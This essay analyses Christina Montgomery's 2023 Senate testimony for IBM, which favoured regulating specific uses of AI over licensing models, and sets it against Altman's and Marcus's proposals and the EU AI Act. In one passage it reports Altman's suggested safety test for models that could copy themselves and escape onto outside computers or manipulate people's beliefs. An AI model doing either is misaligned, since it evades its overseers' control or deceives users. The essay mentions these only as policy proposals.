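# Christina Montgomery and IBM's case for precision AI regulation over licensing

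## The May 2023 Senate hearing and Montgomery's answers on licensing

Christina Montgomery is a lawyer who ran privacy and AI governance at IBM until May 2025. On 16 May 2023 she testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. She asked for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for specific uses of AI and makes them stricter for riskier uses. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. Both wanted a new federal agency and a requirement that companies get a licence for some AI models.

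In her proposals, Montgomery opposed an agency and licences for AI, while the other two witnesses asked for both. Her opposition was softer when senators questioned her.

### Montgomery and IBM

Montgomery had worked at IBM for about 30 years when she left, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). She had been corporate secretary to IBM's board of directors, and by 2023 she was vice president and chief privacy and trust officer, in charge of the company's privacy programme worldwide. She also created and co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, according to *Christina Montgomery*, a profile from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). The Ethics Board is an internal committee that reviews proposed uses of technology and decides company policy on them. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer,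 IBM*, Montgomery (2023) told senators that the Ethics Board was central to IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also named Montgomery one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President on matters such as American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science and the effects on the workforce. The committee scheduled its first meeting for May 2022, and its members included people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, several universities and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. At the Senate hearing, though, she spoke for IBM. In May 2025 she moved from IBM to General Motors as chief privacy and trust officer. The International Association of Privacy Professionals lists her in that post and as vice chair of its board for 2026.

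IBM sells AI to businesses. In her written testimony, Montgomery said that it was "not a consumer-facing company" and described clients who use its tools to run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and catch fraud in financial networks. IBM sold these tools under the Watson name and had just announced an extension called watsonx. OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, gave anyone with a browser access to a general-purpose model, which can be used for many different tasks. IBM's clients mostly bought AI for specific tasks, so rules for each use would have seemed natural to a company in its position.

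### Why the Senate held the hearing

The hearing came six months after the launch of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened with a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked the room to imagine the same tools producing an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

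He called the hearing mainly because "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," as he put it in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), and he wanted rules for AI before the harms arrived. He said some already had, including disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. He planned the session as the first of a series. Several senators used their time to find out what the technology could do.

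The mood was friendly. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation, and asked Montgomery what had changed. She answered that nothing had changed for IBM, which had been calling for precision regulation for years. The senators were warmest towards Altman, though. Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted the remark and identified a licensing regime as the centrepiece of Altman's testimony.

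### An agency and a licence are different things

Senators kept conflating two questions: whether Congress should create a new federal agency for AI, and whether developers should need a revocable government license to build or release certain models.

Whether to license AI and whether to create a new agency are separate questions. Congress could tell an existing regulator to issue licences for AI in its own field, without creating a new agency. It could also create an agency that monitors the industry, studies new risks and orders dangerous products off the market, but has no licensing power.

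Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency for AI that "issues them a license and can take it away". His model was nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs construction. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison later in the morning. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Cory Booker of New Jersey among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, so Montgomery was arguing against the prevailing view there.

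### Three proposals, three triggers

The witnesses disagreed about what should bring an AI system under special rules. Altman thought it should be what the model can do, Marcus how many people it reaches, and Montgomery what people use it for.

Altman gave Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana a three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

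Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on the hard part, which is where to set the threshold. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on abilities. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. Startups, academic researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman acknowledged that his list was off the cuff, and the manipulation example is loose. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the persuasive power of such models was among his greatest concerns, so it is not clear that the models of 2023 fell below that threshold.

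Yet Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the licensing scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human abilities, and not for what models could do at the time. He was also flexible about the form of regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", and registration is a much lighter duty because a company has to tell the government about its model rather than wait for permission. When Altman next testified in Congress, two years later, his emphasis had changed, and Fortune reported him warning that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI.

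Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. Before a wide release, a company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He said releasing a system to a million or ten million people might be acceptable because problems would show up early enough to fix, but a release to 100 million needed outside review. After release, a "nimble monitoring agency" would track products and could recall them. He also asked for public money for research on making AI safe and trustworthy.

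Durbin asked Marcus which existing body could do all this. Marcus said that several could help, naming the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation. He argued that there were too many risks, and that the field moved too quickly, for each agency to handle its own piece. He also wanted an international agency. He said more than once that designing agencies was not his field.

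Montgomery wanted Congress to govern the use of AI in specific cases, "not regulating the technology itself". In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and the safety rules for desks and aeroplanes do not depend primarily on the wrench. On this view, the same model might carry almost no special duties when it recommends restaurants and heavy ones when it helps a bank decide who gets credit. Her opening statement did not discuss an AI agency or the licensing of models.

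### Graham: "some of them, potentially, yes"

Graham asked Altman whether developers should need a licence and whether an agency should oversee them. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus agreed "absolutely". When Graham asked Montgomery, she said that she "would have some nuances" and that Congress should build on what it already had.

Graham objected that no working agency existed. Montgomery replied that there was none "that regulates the technology", and he asked whether there should be. "I don't think so," she said, and began to explain, but Graham cut in to sum up IBM's position as saying that no agency was needed. His summary was a little broader than her answer. She had rejected an agency for the technology itself, which was consistent with IBM's preference for regulating uses, but she had not said that regulators needed nothing new.

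He then asked whether these tools should require a licence. When Montgomery began a general answer, he told her it was a simple question, and she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". She had started to say that the law must first define the risks when he changed the subject to liability.

Those five words fall short of a proposal. Montgomery said them under pressure, hedged them twice and never got to finish the thought. But she did not reject licensing, and taken literally, her answer is closer to Altman's position than the usual contrast suggests, because Altman did not want every model licensed either. They differ on how to decide what needs a licence. Altman would have decided by a model's capability, while Montgomery's unfinished sentence suggests deciding by risk, which in IBM's scheme depends on how a system is used. On that reading, she could accept a licence for a system that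 supports medical decisions and still reject one for training a powerful general-purpose model. However, Graham had asked about a licence "to produce one of these tools", and she did not correct him, so it is unclear from the record which kind she had in mind.

Montgomery got to explain her position on the agency a few minutes later, when she returned to it unprompted while answering Senator Chris Coons of Delaware on another point. Her reason was that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields, and she did not want to slow down the regulation of present risks. When Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she immediately agreed.

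### Kennedy and Booker

Kennedy's question was the most open of the morning, so it is the best guide to Montgomery's priorities. He asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Montgomery went first and began with transparency. When Kennedy asked what that meant, she said it meant disclosing the data used to train a model and how the model performs, along with continuous governance. He then asked who would do the governing and which rules would apply.

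Montgomery took several tries to give a concrete answer. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would outlaw some uses as too dangerous. Kennedy asked if she meant a law permitting AI for some uses and forbidding it for others. She said Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses, then require transparency, protection for training data, and impact assessments, in which a company documents how its system may affect people. Her list included neither an agency nor a licence. Altman's list began with both, and Marcus's began with a review before release, followed by a monitoring agency.

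Booker, who disclosed that both his parents had worked for IBM, approached her more gently. He compared AI to cars, which several federal agencies regulate, one for emissions, another for road safety, and a third for commercial trucks and buses. He said nobody could yet list all the high-risk uses of AI, so surely she could imagine the need for something specific, like the nimble monitoring agency Marcus had described. Montgomery answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes."

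Booker asked Montgomery, for the record, whether she would encourage Congress to work out "the right tailored agency" in addition to regulating with what it already had. She replied in different terms, saying that Congress should learn how AI works, keep track of new risks, and have the expertise and means to regulate "the uses of the technology". She ended her answer with "So, yes."

This is hard to reconcile with "I don't think so" if both answers concern the same agency, but they may not. Graham proposed an agency to license the technology, while Booker proposed one to monitor it and catch what existing regulators miss, and did not mention licences. Montgomery could consistently reject the first and imagine the second, and her rewording, which stressed uses, suggests that she was trying to. Or she may simply have been agreeing with a friendly senator whose question contained the answer.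 Either way, she had now conceded, each time at a senator's prompting, that some licences might be justified and that a new agency might be needed, though never as a combined regime.

The concession made little impression. Welch, who spoke next and had sat through the whole hearing, said that "two of the three" witnesses wanted an agency. When he asked about the risks of creating one, Altman worried about losing ground to China and burdening small companies. Marcus worried about regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Montgomery worried that companies would escape responsibility for harms they were already causing. She said that, "agency or no agency," they had to answer for the AI they deployed.

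Press coverage mostly oversimplified her position. The IAPP's report listed her proposal to regulate specific uses of AI alongside Altman's call for licences and Marcus's for a Cabinet-level organisation, but quoted neither of her concessions. The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* overstated her support for licensing when it reported that all three witnesses "advocated for giving out licenses". Only Altman and Marcus did so, while Montgomery conceded, when asked, that some tools might need one.

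Three weeks later, Montgomery replied to Durbin's written question about which specific guardrails she supported. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), dated 5 June, lists seven. They include neither licences nor a new agency, and existing regulators with technical expertise would handle enforcement. The closest she came to her answer to Booker was a call for "mechanisms for identifying gaps in the existing regulatory system", meaning harms to consumers that no current agency has the power to remedy. She did not say who should fill those gaps.

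## What precision regulation would require

The idea Montgomery presented to the Senate was more than three years old. In January 2020 IBM had published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, the directors of its policy lab in Washington and Brussels. The paper explains the mechanics more fully than Montgomery later did. Her version differs from the paper's on who decides that a system is risky and what its maker must reveal.

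### The 2020 paper

Hagemann and Leclerc started from three principles they called pillars. A company's accountability should depend on the risk of the application and the company's role in it. People should be able to find out where an AI system operates, how it is used and why it produced a given result. Companies should test for bias before they deploy a system and while it is running.

From these came five duties for companies:

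1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for the company's internal rules.
2. Assess each system's potential for harm, in more depth where the risk is higher.
3. Tell consumers and business customers what the system is for.
4. Be able to explain any result with significant consequences for a person, which means keeping records of the input and training data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before and after the system goes into use.

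These duties increase with the system's risk level, which the company sets itself in an initial assessment. It considers what the system is for, who will use it, how much of the process is automated, and how far the user relies on the output. For example, software that flags suspicious insurance claims involves little automation or reliance if an investigator reviews every flagged claim and decides independently, but the same software involves a lot of both if the insurer refuses flagged claims automatically. A low-risk system needs only a cursory appraisal. For a high-risk system, the company must make a detailed assessment, document it, keep it for a minimum period and have it ready for an audit.

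Hagemann and Leclerc gave no weights for these factors and named nobody to check the company's initial assessment. This is a weakness because the company's other duties increase with the risk it finds, which gives it a reason to understate that risk.

Hagemann and Leclerc also divided companies into "providers" and "owners". Providers contribute research, tools and the software interfaces that let other programs use an AI system. Owners train, run or control the models that go into commercial use. A company can be both. This division resembles the one between developers and deployers, but it puts training on the owner's side. That would suit a bank that trained a credit model on its own records. The developer of a large general-purpose model, however, trains it and also sells access to it, so it would be both a provider and an owner, while the client that uses the model may never have trained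 anything.

Governments would have a modest role. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted them to bring companies and others together through standards bodies, such as NIST in the United States and CENELEC in Europe, and to help pay for test facilities. Companies that certified their compliance with recognised standards could get some protection from liability. They wrote that good bias testing could come about "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". At least one of the five duties, bias testing, would therefore have rested largely on standards that companies adopt by choice, which is a weaker requirement than the word "regulation" suggests.

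### The four rules of 2023

In her written testimony, Montgomery cut the framework to four rules, addressed to Congress.

The first, stricter rules for riskier uses, is the 2020 principle unchanged.

Her second rule called for "clear guidance" on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that developers and deployers would share one definition. A company would look up its use in that guidance, which would replace the self-assessment proposed in the 2020 paper. She did not say who should write the guidance, though her answer to Senator Kennedy suggests Congress. On how to judge risk, she said only that one can do so "in part" by how large a harm would be and how likely it is.

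The third rule is disclosure, which covers two separate duties. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. Developers should have to disclose technical information about how they built a model and how it performs, as well as the data they trained it on.

Finally, Montgomery argues that companies should carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses, including tests for bias, and attest that they have done so. For certain high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, she says the deployer should also keep monitoring and re-testing after launch.

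The 2020 duty to explain individual results is missing from the four rules, although Montgomery did name explainability when Kennedy questioned her.

### The ethics board and facial recognition

Montgomery listed companies' internal duties separately. Each company should designate a lead AI ethics official and set up an AI ethics board or something similar. She wrote that companies "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, which leaves open whether the law should compel it. IBM's own board runs internal training and works through a network of ethics contacts across the company.

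Her example of the board at work was IBM's exit from general-purpose facial recognition. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that the company announced the decision in a letter to members of Congress, in which its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, condemned the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights. IBM continued to support existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

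The example is fairly weak evidence for ethics boards. Krishna's letter was about racial justice and named George Floyd, whose killing had set off protests across the country, so IBM had strong reasons to act even without a board. The only testimony that the board was central comes from Montgomery, who co-chaired it.

It is also an odd example for someone who compares AI to a wrench, because Krishna objected to particular uses and IBM responded by no longer selling the tool. This is not a contradiction, since a company's choice about its own products does not bind everyone else. But a firm that sells general-purpose software often cannot control what a police force later does with it, so withdrawing the product may be the only effective step it can take. Developers of language models face the same difficulty.

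### One model, two clients

Montgomery contrasts restaurant tips with credit decisions. Suppose one developer sells access to the same language model to a restaurant guide and a bank.

The restaurant guide only has to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and whether they can reach a person. It needs no impact assessment. Hagemann and Leclerc might have asked for even less, since they thought benign applications might not need the disclosure that riskier ones do.

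The bank has to produce an impact assessment, which might test whether the system recommends refusal more often for one ethnic group than for another with similar finances. It is less clear whether the bank must also keep re-testing the system, because Montgomery attached that duty to "certain" high-risk systems without listing them, though elsewhere in the testimony she named credit applications as a use of particularly high concern. Ordinary discrimination law applies throughout. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she told Senator Hawley that "AI is not a shield" and that a lender that discriminates is responsible whether a tool or a person made the decision.

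In both cases, the developer has the same duty to disclose technical information about the model and its training data. The testimony does not limit this duty to high-risk uses.

It remains unsettled how some of the responsibility would be divided between the bank and the developer. Montgomery wrote that "companies" should assess "their systems", which could mean either or both. The bank knows its applicants, while the developer knows what went into the model. In her written answers of June 2023, Montgomery said that rules should target whoever is "best equipped to remediate problems". That principle is sensible, but here it could apply to either company, depending on whether the bias comes from the model or from how the bank uses it.

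The disclosure rule may also fail to cover the loan applicant. It applies to people who interact with an AI system, and an applicant who fills in a form that the bank then feeds to the model never interacts with the system. The 2020 paper dealt with this case better, because it required an explanation of any result with significant consequences for a person.

Precision regulation would also have to define where high risk begins. Credit decisions and restaurant tips are easy to classify, but Montgomery gave no number or test for the uses in between. The bank might use the model only to summarise applications for a loan officer who makes the decision. That "supports" a credit decision, but the risk depends on whether the officer reads the file or just the summary. Or the restaurant guide might start telling people with nut allergies which dishes are safe. Restaurant advice would probably not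 appear on a list of high-risk uses, but it might qualify under a calculation of magnitude and likelihood, since a wrong answer could kill someone and a small chance of error adds up over millions of users. Montgomery wanted both a list and a calculation, and did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

### Disclosure about the model itself

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. But the developer in the example has to publish facts about its model before anyone has chosen a use for it, which on a plain reading is a rule about the technology.

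A duty to disclose is much lighter than a licence because it does not stop anyone from building a model or require them to change it. It also helps rules on uses work. A bank can test a purchased model from the outside, but if it knows nothing about the training data, it will struggle to find the source of a bias or guess where else to look. IBM already gave clients AI Factsheets, which Montgomery compared to nutrition labels. If the purpose of disclosure is to support rules on uses, then precision regulation means leaving the technology itself unrestricted while requiring enough information about it to govern its uses.

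However, Montgomery's stated reason for the disclosure was to give "society" better visibility into how models operate, which goes well beyond informing clients. The disclosure is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Hagemann and Leclerc wanted companies to keep records of training data but said explicitly that disclosure would not extend to trade secrets. For many developers, the composition of the training data is a trade secret. Montgomery did not say whether a developer would have to publish the data, a list of sources or a general description, which would impose very different burdens.

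Montgomery also described the disclosure requirement in different ways. The first reform she named to Senator Kennedy was disclosure of training data. When Senator Coons asked about elections, she said that any algorithm "used in that context" should come with disclosure about its data and performance. This version fits precision regulation much better, because a high-risk use triggers the duty. Three weeks later, her written list of guardrails asked for disclosure only in "consumer-facing uses of AI" and did not mention training data. The points on the list were short, so the omission may not mean she had changed her position.

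IBM's advice on foundation models, its usual term for general-purpose models, has the same ambiguity. *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, which Montgomery wrote with Francesca Rossi and Joshua New, asked for rules that focus on deployers and stay "technology neutral". Its first of four requests was to promote transparency. A deployer can be transparent about a model only if the developer has been transparent with the deployer, so some duty on developers seems hard to avoid.

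### The EU AI Act

When Coons asked whether the European Union was going in the right direction, Montgomery called the conception of its AI Act "very consistent" with precision regulation. The Act became law in 2024 and provides a detailed example of her approach in legislation.

The European Commission describes four tiers of AI systems under the Act. The first tier bans practices that carry unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk uses, including credit scoring, sorting job applications and assessing evidence for police. The third requires transparency, so chatbot users must know that they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers everything else, such as spam filters, and adds no new rules.

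In the two-client example, then, the restaurant chatbot has to identify itself and the bank's credit system is high-risk. The Act's definition of risk is also close to Montgomery's. It combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. But companies do not have to make that calculation for each product, because legislators have already sorted a list of uses by risk. A list is easier to apply, but some borderline cases are still hard to classify. In 2026 the Commission was still drafting guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

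The duties for high-risk systems go well beyond an impact assessment. Before a system reaches the market, its developer must manage its risks, use high-quality data, keep activity logs, write detailed documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer must then oversee and monitor the system. In her testimony, Montgomery put more emphasis on the deployer's duties.

The larger departure from precision regulation is a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, regardless of how they are used. Developers must follow transparency and copyright rules and publish a summary of their training content that covers the large datasets and main web domains they used. This is close to what Montgomery had asked for, and it specifies how much developers must reveal, which she had left open.

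Developers of models that may pose systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce those risks. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest to set. The Commission explains that a model could carry systemic risk if it is "very capable or widely used", which includes both Altman's test of capability and Marcus's test of reach. Neither test depends on what a particular client does with the model. The developer needs no licence, but the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and impose fines.

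In a critique of the Act, Ebers (2024) asks whether its rules for general-purpose models contradict its risk-based approach. The disclosure duties probably do not, because, as noted above, they help deployers manage the risk of a use. The systemic-risk duties are harder to reconcile with Montgomery's Senate testimony. She called it "a serious error" to respond to generative AI by regulating the technology apart from its application, and these duties apply before there is an application. They can still be called risk-based, but only if the risk is attributed to the model instead of its use.

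In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start on 2 August.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including chatbot disclosure, and enforcement by the AI Office |
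| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The reason was mostly practical. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to define the high-risk duties in technical terms, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. National authorities were late too. Hagemann and Leclerc had suggested CENELEC for this sort of work in 2020.

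The National Law Review noted that the postponement covers credit assessment, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* pointed out that it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. So in December 2026 the developer in the example already has duties under the Act that the AI Office can enforce, while the duties for the bank's credit system are a year away. If that system is on the market before its duties begin, they will apply only once its design changes significantly. A regulator following Montgomery's advice would have started with the bank. The delay suggests that rules for uses are slow to build, because each high-risk use needs standards and a competent authority, whereas the model rules apply to far fewer companies. It does not prove that rules for uses are unworkable, and other laws still bind European lenders.

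## The arguments against an AI agency and licences, and the objections to them

Montgomery argued against an agency and against licences at different times, and most of her premises count against only one of the two proposals. *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, which she published in The Hill a week after the hearing, opposes a new regulator but does not discuss licences. She argued against licences in a 2024 video talk for IBM's AI Academy, *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*, although IBM had opposed them by July 2023.

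### The wrench

Montgomery's wrench analogy rests on the claim that AI is just a tool, so the law should regulate how people use it. If that is right, it is a reason not to license models, but hardly a reason to reject an agency, which could regulate uses as easily as tools.

The analogy also does not count against licensing some uses. One of Montgomery's examples was an aeroplane, and an airline cannot fly passengers in one until aviation regulators have certified it. A legislator following the analogy might well require a licence for the riskiest uses of AI, which fits her answer to Graham ("some of them, potentially, yes") better than her later position.

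Senator Hirono objected that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on use could separate the two. Hirono was almost out of time, and Montgomery did not get to answer.

The objection is a good one because people choose what to use a chatbot for as they type, and may choose a different use a minute later. A manufacturer, by contrast, decides to build an aeroplane long before anyone flies in it, so a regulator has something to inspect. No company has adopted election fraud as a use case, so no company would have written an impact assessment for it. The chatbot would probably count as low-risk, since Montgomery's low-risk example was a chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts emails.

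Her other answers that morning suggest a partial reply. She told Senator Blumenthal that misinformation was among the highest-risk areas and that people needed to know which content AI had generated. Fraud is also illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. But a fraudster will not label his output, and prosecution comes after the election. So Hirono's objection holds for general-purpose chatbots, but it has little force against the single-task systems that IBM usually sells to clients. Nor does it show that licences would work better. A model that can write jokes can also write a false notice about a polling place, and a test before release could not easily remove one ability and keep the other. Hirono herself said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so much.

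Marcus's comparison with drugs challenges the analogy, because regulators review a drug before a company can sell it. He gave the senators an example from that spring, when OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. Within weeks, an outside developer had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a model use the internet and work with source code more independently. Marcus wanted an external agency to ask about cybersecurity before a company released something like that. This is a problem for Montgomery's approach, since nobody could have put Auto-GPT on a list of uses before it existed.

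The drug comparison only partly supports Marcus. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions, based on evidence about those conditions, so drug law partly regulates by use. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to show that the model's benefits outweigh its harms across everything people might ask it to do, and no trial could cover that range. Reviewers could still test for a few severe dangers, which is closer to what Altman proposed.

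### "Every agency an AI agency"

Montgomery's main argument in The Hill was that existing agencies have expertise that a new AI agency would lack. The Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration understands cars, so she argued that they should regulate AI in trains and in self-driving systems. IBM made the same argument to the White House science office in July 2023, when Axios reported that Google also preferred to rely on existing agencies. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was still making a version of it in 2026. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that banking regulators were always going to regulate the use of AI in banking.

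This is a good reason not to have a new AI agency regulate trains and cars, but it is not an argument against licences, because the highway agency could license self-driving systems.

Montgomery had accepted Senator Coons's objection that the existing agencies lack money and legal powers, and she proposes a remedy in her article. Congress would tell agencies to use the authority they already have, and would pay for them to hire AI experts and work with businesses and universities. It would also charter an "AI Center of Competence" within the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, or within the White House science office. The Center would advise agencies and keep them up to date but would not regulate anyone.

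She also asked for a national privacy law or a separate AI law under which nobody would face a consequential decision influenced by AI unless the use was transparent and came with basic information about the model, including its bias test results. This would help the loan applicant whom the disclosure rule in her testimony seems to miss.

The Center deals with only part of Coons's objection. It could help officials who do not understand a model, but not an agency that has no legal power over a harm. Montgomery's proposed law would close some of those gaps in legal power, mainly for personal data and consequential decisions, but it would do little about, for example, a chatbot that gives the public dangerous medical advice. In her written answers of June 2023, Montgomery also opposed a private right of action, which would let harmed people sue under the new law. She thought existing common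 law could handle most liability questions, but the new duties would still depend on agencies that she had agreed were too weak.

The Center also goes a long way towards meeting Marcus's case for a single organisation. Montgomery accepted that agencies need a shared pool of experts, so she and Marcus still disagree only about whether the pool should have any power of its own. She would also have agencies learn about AI partly from businesses, which is sensible given where the experts work, but carries some risk of the regulatory capture that IBM later warned about.

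Blumenthal's doubts about resources apply to both plans. He said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that companies would outmaneuver them if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. American Banker reported this as hesitation about a new agency. Montgomery similarly argued in The Hill that a new regulator would face the same tight budgets as existing ones. But tight budgets would also make it difficult to equip every agency to understand AI, and doing so could cost more than equipping one.

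### The years a new agency would take

Montgomery also argued that an agency would take years to create and would add red tape and overlapping authority. The argument applies only to a new agency, since Congress could give licensing powers to an existing regulator.

Booker proposed doing both. His example of cars suggests some overlap between regulators is normal, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce existing law while Congress designs something new. Montgomery agreed with him at the hearing, but she later argued against a stand-alone regulator again in The Hill. She did not mention the exchange or explain why Congress could not do both.

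Montgomery could have argued that Congress has limited attention and may treat creating an agency as a substitute for dealing with the harms. That fear is reasonable and close to what she told Senator Welch about companies escaping responsibility. But it doesn't justify putting off work on an agency, as long as current law is still enforced.

Welch countered Montgomery's position by pointing out that Congress had set up an independent commission when railways were exploiting farmers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission when Wall Street had no rules. Montgomery wrote that America has a "checkered history" with new agencies. That may be true, but the agencies whose expertise she praised were once new too.

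The argument that a new agency would take too long to build also gets weaker with time. If it takes three years, an agency begun in the summer of 2023 would have been ready in the summer of 2026. Rules for particular uses of AI can be slow too, as the delay to the EU's high-risk duties showed. Montgomery is right that existing agencies can move faster where existing law covers the harm. An American regulator can already act against a lender that discriminates, for example. But if existing law doesn't cover a harm, Congress has to pass a new one under either approach.

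### Licences, open models and IBM's interests

In her AI Academy talk, Montgomery said that licensing would determine who could take part in the AI market and could consolidate it around a handful of companies. This argument counts against an AI agency only if the agency issues licences. According to Axios, IBM had told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" to the many companies that help build and supply AI. IBM also said, in a statement that IT-Online reprinted, that licences would raise costs and risk regulatory capture.

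One concern is cost. Lawyers, tests and audits cost a startup nearly as much as a large company, and the startup has fewer customers to pay for them. Another is control, especially for open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and change it. If an agency revokes the licence, the developer cannot retrieve the copies. Axios reported fears that a licensing regime would hurt open models first, because a licence probably requires one party to control the model.

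Altman's threshold deals fairly well with cost, since it would spare most small developers. It does not solve the problem of control, because the developer of an open model powerful enough to need a licence might be unable to meet the licence's conditions. Setting the threshold is also hard. Microsoft proposed using computing power until someone worked out how to measure capability, but experts told Axios that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk.

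Marcus shared the worry about large firms. He told Welch that regulation could become something like greenwashing, where little changes except that small companies cannot afford to comply. He still wanted an agency and a review before release. Senator Hawley said at the hearing that agencies usually get captured by the interests they regulate. By July his framework for AI legislation included licensing, though he described it to Axios as closer to a disclosure requirement that smaller companies could meet.

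The best evidence for Montgomery's fear comes from Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) by Tom Wheeler, who rejected half of her conclusion. From 2013 to 2017, Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. He wrote that these licences were originally meant to serve the public interest but had come to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters, for example, had got the FCC to weaken or drop its expectations about fairness and diversity of voices.

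Radio is an imperfect comparison. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference, so a spectrum licence has to keep others out. An AI licence could go to every developer that met the standard, and Wheeler acknowledged that AI models are not scarce the way airwaves are. So his experience is better evidence that licence holders gain influence over their regulator than that licences must create monopolies.

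Wheeler also thought that Altman's threshold would miss too much. People could adapt a free open model that fell below it for fraud, much as pirate broadcasters operate without a licence. He recalled shutting down one station that was just a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. This is a problem for Altman's proposal, because the exemption that protects small developers also leaves their models outside the licensing regime.

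Wheeler concluded that Altman's plan was "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted a dedicated federal regulator to enforce standards for all AI, but no licences. The standards would concern effects, as when the FCC checked the radio signal from a Tickle Me Elmo doll without telling the manufacturer how to design the toy. This is close in spirit to precision regulation. But Wheeler thought that existing laws and agencies, built for an industrial economy, were often inadequate for AI. He had run one of those agencies, which makes this a serious objection to Montgomery's plan to rely on them. Brookings disclosed that its donors include Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies from both sides of the dispute.

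IBM had its own stake in how AI was regulated, though Montgomery wrote in The Hill that the case against a single regulator did not rest on "ideology or corporate self-interest". Six months later, in December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Hugging Face and NASA. Montgomery said in her talk that support for regulating uses was one reason for founding it. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, reported that the dispute was partly about who would profit from AI, and linked it to IBM's early support for the open-source Linux operating system. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, accused the company's rivals of using fears about open-source software to capture regulators.

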